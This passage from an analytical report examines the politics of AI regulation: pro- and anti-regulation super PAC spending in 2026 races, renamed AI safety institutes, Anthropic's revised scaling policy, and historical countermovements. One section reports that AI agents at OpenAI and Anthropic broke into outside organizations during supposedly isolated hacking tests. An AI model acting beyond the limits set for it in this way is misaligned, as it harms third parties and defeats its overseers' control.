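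Bores still lost, with 35% to Micah Lasher's 39.1% when 85% of the vote had been counted. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, had 11%. Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul endorsed Lasher, and a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting him, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores.

The result gave the opposition very little in policy. Leading the Future had spent $8 million to defeat the author of the RAISE Act, an AI safety law. Lasher, who won, had co-sponsored the act and supported a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. In his victory speech he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". The spending may have been more effective as a warning to other legislators, since few of them can count on $15 million from allies. But such a warning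 works by keeping legislators from introducing bills, so its success is hard to observe.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, argued that the attack had backfired. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash had brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. The rise is consistent with a backlash, but Public First was spending heavily during the same months, and little-known candidates often start low in a crowded field. The advertisements could have turned some viewers against him while winning him votes among people who read about them, and nobody knows which effect was larger.

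Both sides claimed some satisfaction. In his concession speech, Bores said the "AI oligarchs" had "set out to make people afraid to stand up to them", and he thought they had failed, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). Vlasto did not celebrate, and told Axios that Leading the Future would keep supporting candidates who wanted a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails", which was softer language than the network had used at its launch.

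Leading the Future then became more cautious. On September 16 it announced $2 million for Republican Senate candidates in states including Louisiana, Mississippi, South Carolina and South Dakota, all of which Trump had won easily. By October 26 it had spent $7.4 million on the general election, only 31% of it on competitive races, and still held $34 million in cash. Public First spent nothing on the general election until the last days of October, when it spent $1.1 million. Sledge calculated from the filings that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general elections.

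Some of the network's critics tried to make its money a liability. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* asks politicians to pledge to refuse help from Leading the Future, and lists the climate group Sunrise and the progressive group Indivisible among more than 50 organizations behind the campaign. The pledge can make the super PAC's advertisements embarrassing for a candidate in a Democratic primary, but it can't stop them, because a super PAC can spend on a candidate's behalf without asking.

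### What the November results measure

Leading the Future did better than Public First in the November election, according to figures NDTV Profit published that week. Forty-one of the 48 congressional candidates it backed won (85%), compared with 10 of Public First's 17 (59%). Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, or about $1.1 million per candidate, while Public First spent more than $63 million, or about $3.7 million per candidate.

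Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided at that point. One was the Mississippi Senate race, in which Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith lost to Scott Colom, the first Democrat to win a Senate election there since 1982 (CBS News' *Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi 2026 Senate race, flipping seat in upset* (2026)). The other was probably Jay Obernolte's House race in California. The network supported him in the primary (Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026)), and the Associated Press did not call the election for him until November 16. If neither race was among the 41, the final record is 42 out of 48, or about 88%.

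Obernolte's reelection may matter more to the opposition than most of the other wins, because he is the leading Republican author of a bill to preempt state AI laws. He led by only a few thousand votes in a district that California Democrats had drawn to be safely Republican, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Republican Rep. Obernolte declared winner in tight Southern California congressional race* (2026). Three House races elsewhere were still undecided on December 2, when Democrats had at least 259 of the 435 seats (Skinner, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, 2026).

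A win rate says little about influence, which depends on how much the money changed each candidate's chances. If $p_i$ is candidate $i$'s chance of winning with a network's help and $q_i$ is the chance without it, the number of extra seats the network can expect is

$$\sum_i (p_i - q_i)$$

Suppose one network backs 48 candidates who would each have a 90% chance of winning without its help. It should expect about 43 winners even if its money has no effect. Suppose another backs 17 candidates who each have a 50% chance and raises that to 59%. It should expect only about 10 winners, but one or two of them would have lost without its help. Leading the Future's record looks more like the first example, since it favored safe seats and backed many incumbents. This doesn't show that Public First's record looks like the second, because nobody has good estimates of $q_i$ for either group.

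Much of the influence also came in the primaries, where both networks spent most of their money. In a district that one party nearly always wins, the primary decides who goes to Congress. Leading the Future spent $750,000 on advertising for Chris Gober in a Texas primary, and about $500,000 each on the primaries of Jessica Steinmann in Texas and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. All three won their nominations. Axios wrote in March that their seats were all but guaranteed, but Buckhout lost in November. Public First's most plausible case for having changed a result is the primary of Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who co-chairs her party's House commission on AI. It spent $1.6 million supporting her, and just after the vote she led by little more than 1,000 votes. In a race that close, the money could easily have been decisive, but so could almost any other factor.

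The cost per candidate is misleading too, because it divides all of a network's spending by the number of candidates the network supported. The $8 million Leading the Future spent against Bores is about 15% of its total, and it helped none of the 48 candidates the network supported. Without that spending, the average falls to about $960,000. Public First's average also depends heavily on the Bores race. If Bores was one of its 17 candidates, it spent an average of about $3 million on each of the other 16.

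Even the totals are hard to compare. The $63 million is Public First's own figure. HR NEWS, relaying Sledge's analysis, puts the two networks' combined spending in the primaries at $50.7 million. Adding their general election spending through October 26 brings this to about $59 million, roughly half of the $117 million in the November totals. Nonprofit advertising, state races, gifts to other committees and the last week of the campaign could account for the difference. ynet gives $44.4 million for groups that favor regulation and $27.9 million for the industry's side. Public First or its allies have the larger figure in both the November totals and ynet's numbers, contrary to what the networks' 2025 announcements suggested.

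Winning candidates also don't always agree with the donors who helped them, though those donors may still get meetings with them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and came out for state AI regulations that the network's donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's top beneficiaries, said after the election that AI could cure cancer but "could also destroy our kids", and asked for federal guardrails. Jimmy Panetta of California, who received nearly $600,000 in support, spoke about innovation and competitiveness in language closer to the network's own.

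### The South Carolina Senate race

Leading the Future's side spent more supporting Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina than any other candidate in the general election. Trump had won the state by 18 points, but Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who campaigned for protecting children online and keeping phones out of schools. Reports of the total spent differ. NDTV Profit gives more than $4.1 million. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) gives $4.8 million and attributes it all to Building the Future, the network's late affiliate. The Daily Caller News Foundation reports only American Mission's share, over $2 million.

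The filings suggest that the $4.8 million figure is right but came from two committees. The $2.51 million that Building the Future spent on a single candidate evidently went to Graham. That leaves about $2.3 million for American Mission, which fits the Daily Caller's figure. UA.News also describes the $4.8 million as the two committees' combined spending. The lower total of $4.1 million may omit some payments that committees reported in the last days of the campaign.

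### Data centers and the Democratic wave

Public anger over data centers very likely moved more votes in November than either network did, if only because the networks spent so little on the November races. About $3 million, or five percent of their direct spending by late October, was spread over every contested congressional race in the country. According to ynet, no Democratic campaign advertisement mentioned data centers between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in this election, and another 387 attacked large technology companies. ynet puts the cost at more than $103 million, apparently for both kinds together.

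Voters had also turned against the technology. In the NBC exit poll, two thirds said that AI would do society more harm than good. In another exit poll result, which the Daily Caller News Foundation took from WIRED, 56% called AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor" in their vote. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data center development. Gina Hinojosa won the governorship of Texas and Sherrod Brown returned to the Senate from Ohio after campaigning on voters' unease about data centers, many of which companies are building in those two states.

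The 56% may overstate the issue's influence, because people asked whether a particular issue affected their vote tend to say yes, and many would have named something else if asked an open question. Rogelberg reported in June that Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, had AI in 29th place among 39 issues, although its importance had grown more than any other's. Opposing a data center didn't always win elections. In Utah, Karianne Lisonbee tried to make a huge proposed project the main issue in her primary against Representative Blake Moore, who declined to oppose it, and Moore won.

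Democrats also had other advantages. CBS News attributed Hyde-Smith's trouble in Mississippi to an unpopular war in Iran and the cost of living. Discontent like that hurts Republicans whatever they think of AI, and Public First lost several of its own Republican candidates to it. A better test would compare how far votes shifted in places with and without a data center dispute, after allowing for how each usually votes. Without one, the safest conclusion is that national discontent with Republicans decided most races and that data centers added to it in some of them.

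Anger at AI also undermined the method that Leading the Future had borrowed from Fairshake. Fairshake could threaten politicians because hardly anyone based their vote on crypto. Once voters disliked AI, a candidate could gain support by opposing it, which may be what happened to Bores. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive group, predicted that members of Congress would fear voters on this issue more than they feared pro-AI spending. But Fairshake also did badly in 2026. It spent $166 million and, according to Miller and colleagues, lost even more heavily than the AI donors, so AI's unpopularity can't fully explain the donors' losses.

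Leading the Future says it will spend on elections again in 2028, and Guardrails Alliance plans to oppose the candidates Leading the Future supports. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that spent $6.5 million on candidates who wanted more regulation, has already begun a $1.1 million study of how to talk to voters about AI, according to Riccardi.

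## How AI safety institutions changed their names, pledges and demands

A movement can change how it talks about itself, as Tomorrow Together hopes to, or change what it asks for. In 2025 the British and American governments removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training models it could not make safe. A new name can mean very little, and an institution can drop a pledge for reasons unrelated to its opponents, so these changes may not be the victories for the opposition that they appear to be.

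An institution retreats when it gives up a demand or a promise, reframes when it keeps the demand but changes the words, and redirects when it takes on new work under an old mandate. It can do all three at once, so telling them apart requires comparing what it committed to do before and after the change.

### The British institute

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to study risks ranging from bias and misinformation to a loss of human control over AI. On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name would "reflect its focus on serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. It also said the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

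Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", which was only partly true. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, which would work with the Home Office on crimes such as making child sexual abuse images, and it stopped working on bias. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* calls the change a significant departure from the original mandate. But the institute kept testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that other programs in his department would deal with bias, and that some risks might come "from the models themselves" and not only from people who misuse them.

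The British government retreated on bias, redirected some effort toward crime, and reframed its work on catastrophic risk. Critics such as Timnit Gebru, who want governments to deal with discrimination, lost more from these changes than people who fear human extinction, who lost almost nothing.

American accelerationists probably had little to do with the change. JD Vance had mocked "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris three days before Kyle's announcement, but that is a short time to plan a new team and a partnership with another ministry. Kyle's ministry may have had Washington in mind when it ruled out work on freedom of speech, since Trump's supporters often described AI safety as censorship, but this is a guess from the wording. Kyle explained to the committee that the change matched "public expectations".

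The change of government better explains the renaming. Labour won power in July 2024 and wanted AI to produce economic growth. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* cites an observation that the government's growth plan never used the words "harm", "safety" or "threat". Ministers also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore uses of AI in public services on the day of the renaming. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, saw a turn toward defense and national security. A budget cut is an unlikely cause, because the institute was adding staff and duties.

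### The American institute

Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced on June 3, 2025, that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. Because the institute's tests were voluntary, it is hard to see how the standards had limited innovators before.

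The center kept much of the institute's technical work and would still sign voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for risks involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. But Lutnick confined these tests to "demonstrable" risks, which could exclude a loss of human control, since nobody can demonstrate that until it is too late. He also gave the center the new jobs of looking for backdoors in foreign AI systems, following the international competition, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The last job could put the center in direct conflict with AI safety advocates abroad.

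Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described it as a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". He was writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards and has good reason to describe an agency it wants to survive as uncontroversial. Carvao (2025) saw a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability toward "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". MacKenzie's description fits the agency's testing program, while Carvao's fits its list of new duties. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes more attention to the potential of commercial AI alongside continued work on safety and vulnerabilities.

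The change of government clearly caused the American renaming. It is less clear that organized opposition did, because some leading developers had wanted to keep the institute and Trump's hostility to Biden's AI policy began before his alliance with venture capitalists.

### The summits

Britain called the first international meeting, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the AI Safety Summit. South Korea called its May 2024 meeting the AI Seoul Summit and added innovation and inclusion to the agenda. France held the AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India held the AI Impact Summit a year later.

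The summits' agendas changed along with their titles. In Seoul, companies still signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. France gave more attention to jobs, investment and the public benefits of AI, while India stressed economic development and wider access to the technology. This was a retreat for anyone who had hoped the meetings would lead to a treaty on catastrophic risk.

But each host set its own agenda, so no single institution retreated. France wanted to attract investment and promote Mistral, a leading French AI company. India wanted poorer countries to share in the gains from AI. Neither government had promised to carry on Britain's program. France had chosen its summit's title before Trump returned to office, so Vance can't have caused the change. He did find a more receptive audience in Paris than he would have at Bletchley Park.

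The summits are therefore a poor example of a countermovement's influence. Safety fell from the top of the agenda mainly because the next hosts cared more about other things. Some of the original work continued outside the summit program. The governments at Bletchley had commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Kyle relied on it when he warned about risks from the models themselves.

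### Funders and nonprofits

Open Philanthropy, the largest effective altruist funder, became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It said it wanted to work with more donors, having long depended on the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its program on "potential risks from advanced AI" also became "Navigating Transformative AI". The program kept funding AI safety work, so this was a reframing. Opponents had targeted the name Open Philanthropy since 2023, which may also have made a new one convenient, but the funder's plan to recruit donors explains the change well enough.

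Some advocacy groups moved in the opposite direction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in January 2024 that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. Its leaders had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, so they changed the institute's priorities and made a harder demand, that governments halt frontier development.

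The Future of Life Institute also hardened its position. It asked for a temporary pause in 2023, but in October 2025 it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 signatures and described the signers as a bipartisan coalition. Leading the Future had launched two months earlier, so the growth of organized opposition had not led the institute to reduce its demands.

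The organizations may have changed in different ways because they depend on different people. Government institutes need ministers' support, and Anthropic needs customers and investors. The two nonprofits rely on donors who already share their fears and may prefer a bold demand to a modest one. If so, opposition in government and the market would soften the language of some AI safety institutions without moderating the movement as a whole.

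### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. PC Gamer quotes the company as saying at the time that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if Anthropic's safety procedures fell behind its models. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the plan as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

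Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026. It separates the measures Anthropic will take regardless of what its competitors do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. The company wrote of the more ambitious industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
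|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models without adequate safeguards | No training or deployment | Delay if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all close competitors have strong safeguards |
| Protection against theft by hostile states | A requirement for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress | A recommendation to the industry |
| Models that could replace an entry-level AI researcher | A written case that the risks are acceptable | No separate threshold |
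| Current protections against help with chemical and biological weapons | A requirement above a set level of capability | A promise to maintain or improve them |
| Public reporting | Summaries of capability and safeguard reports | A report on overall risk every three to six months, including some models in internal use |

This is a smaller retreat than headlines about a broken promise suggested. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the pledge had always contained an escape clause. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could loosen them if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic now starts with looser requirements and will tighten them if others are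 careful or if it is far ahead.

Anthropic had nevertheless benefited from people's belief that the pledge was binding, and Williams and Freund think it failed to correct that belief. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi complained that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but conceded that admitting this openly was better than silently breaking the commitments later. Both criticisms seem fair. A promise that a company can cancel when competition makes it inconvenient does not protect the public much, but people had decided whether to trust or work for Anthropic on the assumption that the pledge would.

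Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The first was that tests of dangerous capabilities had proved ambiguous, so reaching a threshold did not persuade other companies or governments to act. The second was that some of the later requirements were very hard for one company to meet. For instance, the RAND Corporation had judged the highest standard of security against state hackers "currently not possible". The third was "an anti-regulatory political climate".

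The opposition influenced the result indirectly, by helping to create that climate and by fighting laws that would have imposed the same safeguards on every developer. A federal law of that kind would have removed much of the competitive reason to drop the pledge, but Congress might not have passed one anyway, because it would have needed 60 votes in the Senate. Even without organized opponents, Anthropic would still have had ambiguous tests and a security standard nobody could meet.

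Competition is the most direct cause. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also recently expressed doubts about whether one company could slow down without help from regulators.

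The argument has a precise form. Let $u(x,y)$ be the value to a developer of doing $x$ while its rival does $y$, where $P$ means pausing and $C$ means continuing. Anthropic's position is roughly that

$$u(P,P) > u(C,C) > u(P,C)$$

A pause by everyone is the best of these outcomes, and pausing alone is the worst, because the careful company falls behind and the careless one sets the pace. Much then depends on a fourth case, $u(C,P)$, in which the developer continues while its rival pauses. If the developer values this more than a joint pause, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, and any agreement needs enforcement because each side would gain by cheating. If it values a joint pause more, they are in an assurance game, and reliable evidence that the others have stopped may be enough.

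Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors amounts to a claim that it is in an assurance game, in which each player prefers to cooperate if the others do. Outsiders can't easily check this, since a company willing to cheat has reason to make the same promise. Williams and Freund argue that if, as Anthropic reasons, no developer can act alone, the company should campaign harder for rules that bind all of them. Its $40 million for Public First's nonprofit arm partly meets that demand.

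Enterprise AI World's headline links the change to threats from the Defense Department, which was pressing Anthropic that week to drop its limits on military uses of Claude. The timing is probably a coincidence. The new policy did nothing to meet the department's demands, and Anthropic refused them days later. The company also published a safety roadmap and its first risk report with the 19-page policy, and these would have been hard to prepare in response to a sudden threat.

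Anthropic also changed the policy because of its effect inside the company. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could have forced it to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause. Without those consequences, staff may report risks more honestly, but the company can also release a model after they report that its risk is unacceptable. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but it did not renew its promise to do so.

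### The break-ins of July 2026

In mid-July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test that was supposed to be isolated. OpenAI later reported that on July 20 it had recognized its own agents as the likely attackers. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests.

These incidents were a critical event in Meyer and Staggenborg's sense. Advocates had warned for years that AI systems might act outside the limits people set for them, and now they could point to real victims. The incidents did not show that AI would seek power in ordinary use, since the developers had been testing the agents' ability to hack.

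On July 28, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signers, including chief executives and chief scientists, and the total soon passed 1,200. The signers asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to control the pace of automated AI development, meaning the use of AI to build better AI.

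Their request was milder than the word "slowdown" suggests. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the text does not call for a stop or a pause, and thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reads it as a request to prepare for coordination later. The Future of Life Institute had already asked for much more, but by 2026 people building the most advanced systems, and some of their bosses, were themselves asking for a way to slow down.

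The break-ins explain the statement less well than the dates suggest. The statement was published only eight days after OpenAI discovered the break-ins, and collecting more than 1,100 names from competing companies probably took longer. According to Fortune (2026), one of the signers' central concerns was recursive self-improvement, which the break-ins did not involve. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) credits a summer of "extraordinary yet unsettling leaps in capabilities". Those leaps also made the break-ins possible, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

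The developers had also just learned that the US government could slow them down without an agreement. Fortune reports that Anthropic had suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. A company that expects sudden restrictions may prefer predictable ones that also bind its competitors. Fortune suggests that the regulatory environment may explain the statement's careful wording.

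Dario Amodei went further on September 12 in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that developers coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to letting such evaluators in without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Most of this follows from what Anthropic wrote in February, before the break-ins, when it argued that slowing down had to be collective and that third parties should judge whether each developer's case for safety was good enough. The main change was the larger role for outside evaluators. Version 3.0 required an outside review of a risk report only if the model was highly capable and Anthropic had removed a significant part of the text. In April Anthropic also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps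 oversee the company, ask for outside reviews. The September promise was much stronger, but the company had started to expand outside review before July.

AI safety researchers had proposed a way to coordinate a slowdown years before any chief executive was willing to endorse something like it. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposed that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stop certain work, and that other developers be told so they can stop related work too. Everyone would resume only after putting adequate precautions in place. A voluntary version might violate competition law, because rivals would be agreeing to hold back a product, which gives developers one reason to want the government involved.

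OpenAI's demands changed the most, and the break-in is a strong candidate for the cause. The day after the employees published their statement, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow down, and in September the company called for mandatory national rules. Three years of campaigning by AI safety groups had not produced that result, but campaigners had helped make the public wary of AI, which gave OpenAI more to lose from an accident.

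The July incidents mostly made the advocacy groups' existing demands easier to defend. The companies may have hardened their demands because they feared another break-in or because AI was improving so fast. If they feared a break-in, their demands should soften after a year or two without one. Otherwise, they should keep asking for stronger controls even when nothing goes wrong.

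## Earlier conflicts between movements and their opponents

It will take years to learn whether the companies keep asking for controls. Older conflicts have run for decades and can suggest what tends to happen after a victory, a disaster or a loss of money. The conflicts over abortion, guns and climate change can be compared with the one over AI, as can the fight between American employers and the Knights of Labor in the 1880s.

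An earlier case is a good guide to a new one only if the two share whatever produced the earlier result. UC Irvine's *What the gun control movement can learn from the antiabortion movement* (June 10, 2022) presented an article in which David Meyer told gun control activists to take encouragement from the antiabortion movement's victories after a long struggle. Two weeks later the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, the 1973 ruling that had legalized abortion nationally. Meyer's advice was good if persistence won that victory. But the antiabortion movement also needed new justices, and the Court they joined had struck down a New York gun law the day before it overturned Roe.

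Meyer and Staggenborg developed much of their theory from the abortion conflict, so that conflict is more an illustration of the theory than a test of it. All four movements met strong opposition, and a list like this leaves out movements such as the American campaign against drunk driving, which never provoked much of a countermovement. The four cases therefore can't show how often success produces a countermovement, but they are better evidence of what happens once one exists.

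### Abortion

Opponents of abortion were organizing before Roe. Staggenborg writes that they were reacting to looser state laws and to the opening of a freestanding clinic in New York in 1970, and that they drew on the Catholic Church's existing organization. In *Before (and After) Roe v. Wade*, Greenhouse and Siegel (2011) question the popular view that the Court caused the backlash, pointing to the Church's earlier resistance to reform in the legislatures and to Republican efforts to recruit Catholic voters in 1972. Roe therefore enlarged an opposition that smaller victories had already provoked. The largest organizations against AI safety laws likewise appeared while supporters of those laws were winning in the states and before Congress had passed any.

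After Roe, antiabortion groups tried and failed to amend the Constitution. They had more success with the Hyde Amendment, which cut off federal funding for abortions in the late 1970s. They also fought in state legislatures, in court and outside clinics, where some opponents of abortion murdered doctors and staff. Staggenborg thinks this opposition kept the abortion rights movement alive, because the decisive victory in Roe had made it harder to recruit people, and the threats to clinics and the new bills gave them a reason to join.

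This history counts against the claim that crushing victories deter opposition. Only a constitutional amendment or a different Court could undo Roe, so the earlier inequality implies that its opponents had little to gain from organizing. But they could still win smaller restrictions, such as waiting periods, and these wins kept the movement going until the Court changed. Advocates would probably have similar options under a federal law that blocked state AI laws, because they could sue under general laws, defend whatever the statute exempted and campaign for its repeal.

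In Planned Parenthood v. Casey (1992), the Supreme Court kept Roe but allowed restrictions that did not place an "undue burden" on women. Both sides said they had lost. According to Staggenborg, they did so because they understood how well a threat mobilizes supporters. Both had also lost something real, since abortion opponents had hoped to see Roe overturned and abortion-rights supporters now faced new restrictions.

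After Alex Bores lost his Manhattan primary in 2026, AI groups on both sides found something to be pleased about. Abortion groups have done nearly the opposite, probably because they were addressing different people. They need volunteers and small donors, who respond to danger, so they have more reason to advertise a defeat than a super PAC with a few rich donors, which mainly needs legislators to believe that it can help or hurt them.

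Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization, the 2022 ruling that overturned Roe, reversed the two sides' positions. The antiabortion movement had achieved the goal that united it, and its members now disagreed about whether to focus on state bans, travel between states or abortion pills. Abortion rights supporters won a referendum in Kansas, a traditionally Republican state. In Ohio in 2023, their coalition visited 200,000 homes, made more than 700,000 phone calls and put abortion rights into the state constitution. Many other states banned abortion, so these campaigns only partly made up for the loss of Roe.

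### Guns

The National Rifle Association (NRA) began in 1871 as a club to promote marksmanship. Laschever (2017) describes how it became a political force in *Opposing Movement Strategy, Critical Events, and Policy Change*. Congress passed the Gun Control Act in 1968, after the assassinations of Martin Luther King Jr. and Robert Kennedy. The NRA's leaders later tried to return the group to hunting and sport, but hard-liners deposed them at the 1977 convention, and the group began to oppose all new gun restrictions. The 1968 law was at most a distant cause of this change, which came nine years later and resulted directly from the quarrel over leadership.

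By then the NRA already had members. It now offers them insurance, a magazine and travel discounts, which can give gun owners reasons to join unrelated to Congress. These perks ease the usual problem that people benefit from a movement whether or not they contribute. AI safety's opponents have no comparable organization, which may be why Build American AI had to advertise for names.

In *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements*, which covers 1945 to 2015, Laschever and Meyer attributed a side's sustained growth to steadier revenue. Laschever's figures for four leading groups cover the aftermath of the December 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School.

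| Revenue, millions of dollars | Side | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brady Campaign | Gun control | 5.8 | 8.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Everytown for Gun Safety | Gun control | 6.6 | 12.0 | 37.0 | 46.1 |
| NRA | Gun rights | 259.1 | 315.7 | 407.3 | 374.3 |
| Second Amendment Foundation | Gun rights | 6.3 | 6.7 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

Everytown was the only one of the four groups that grew every year, and much of its money came from Michael Bloomberg, the billionaire former mayor of New York. He paid for $12 million of advertising in 2013 and pledged another $50 million in 2014. A rich donor can therefore give a movement the steady income that gun control groups had lacked.

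The NRA's income was less secure than it looked. NOTUS's *The NRA Is Selling Off Its Investments to Make Ends Meet* reports that the NRA's membership dues fell from more than $83 million in 2022 to $51.7 million in 2024, while it paid for a series of lawsuits. Gun control groups increased their outside election spending from $14,000 in 2016 to $18.3 million in 2024, according to OpenSecrets' *Follow the money behind the guns debate*. Laschever and Meyer may still be right that steady revenue sustains growth, but a side can lose that advantage within a few years.

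The conflict over guns is also a precedent for moving the fight to court. After the 1999 Columbine school shooting, gun control groups failed in Congress, then won ballot measures in Colorado and Oregon and sued gun manufacturers. Gun rights groups asked Congress to protect the manufacturers, and in 2005 it barred most such suits. If the lawsuits that California and several nonprofits filed against AI developers in November 2026 begin to succeed, the developers will have the same reason to ask Congress for immunity.

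Even experts have had trouble predicting this conflict. In an article summarized by UC Irvine (2021), Meyer and Laschever did not expect Congress to pass new gun laws, though they noted that gun control groups had grown stronger and the NRA weaker. Thirteen months later, after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Congress passed a modest gun law. The shift in strength they had noted is a plausible reason their forecast was wrong.

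### Climate change

Companies began organizing against climate policy before any binding limit on emissions existed. In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told the Senate that global warming had begun, and the next year oil, coal and car companies helped form the Global Climate Coalition. BP, Shell and Ford had left the coalition by the end of 1999, and it closed in 2002. Research institutes and advocacy groups continued to oppose climate policy.

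Robert Brulle's 2014 study of who funds these groups found that most of the identifiable money from 2003 to 2010 came from conservative foundations and, increasingly, from Donors Trust, which keeps its donors anonymous. In *Obstructing action* (2021), Brulle, Hall and colleagues extended the study to 2018. They examined 508 possible members of the opposition and kept 128 nonprofits, whose yearly contributions rose from $357 million to $808 million.

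Most of that money had nothing to do with climate, because the groups also work on many other issues. To estimate the climate share, Brulle and colleagues collected more than 615,000 documents from the groups' websites and used a statistical model to sort them by topic. If group $i$ spends $E_i$ in a year and $d_i$ of its $D_i$ documents are mainly about climate or energy, their estimate for all the groups is

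$$\sum_i E_i \, \frac{d_i}{D_i}$$

This came to about $36 million a year, compared with average total contributions of $616 million. Quoting the larger figure as the cost of opposing climate policy would overstate that cost by a factor of about 17.

The smaller figure is uncertain too. A web page costs much less than a television campaign, so a group's share of documents may differ from its share of spending. The estimate also omits direct spending by companies and trade associations. Nobody could identify the sources of 74% of the groups' contributions, so industry's share can't be determined from the study. Justin Farrell found in 2016 that groups with corporate funding were more likely to publish polarizing material about climate change, but companies may have chosen to fund groups that already did so.

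The funding's stability is clearer than its origin. The same three institutes, the American Enterprise Institute, the Heritage Foundation and the Hoover Institution, received the most grant money in both of Brulle's studies. Large institutes can oppose climate policy for decades because this work takes up only a small part of their budgets. One of them, the Cato Institute, also opposes AI safety laws and would probably continue to do so even if every donor to Leading the Future lost interest.

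Brulle and colleagues write that conservative foundations give institutions long-term support, while progressive foundations prefer short projects. In the AI conflict, the safety side has had long-term support from a foundation, Coefficient Giving, whereas the opposition's largest fund was initially set up for a single election.

The climate opposition has had considerable success in Congress, which has never put a general price or limit on carbon emissions. Congress subsidized clean energy in 2022, then cut many of the subsidies in 2025. Other obstacles, such as voters' dislike of expensive fuel, could explain part of this record.

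### The Knights of Labor

The Knights of Labor began as a secret society of Philadelphia tailors in 1869 and claimed 700,000 members by 1886, according to HISTORY.com's *Knights of Labor* (2009). A strike victory over the railroad owner Jay Gould had drawn in many of them. The Encyclopedia of Chicago reports that the Knights' membership in the city grew from 1,900 to about 27,000 in a year, as they championed boycotts and sympathy strikes.

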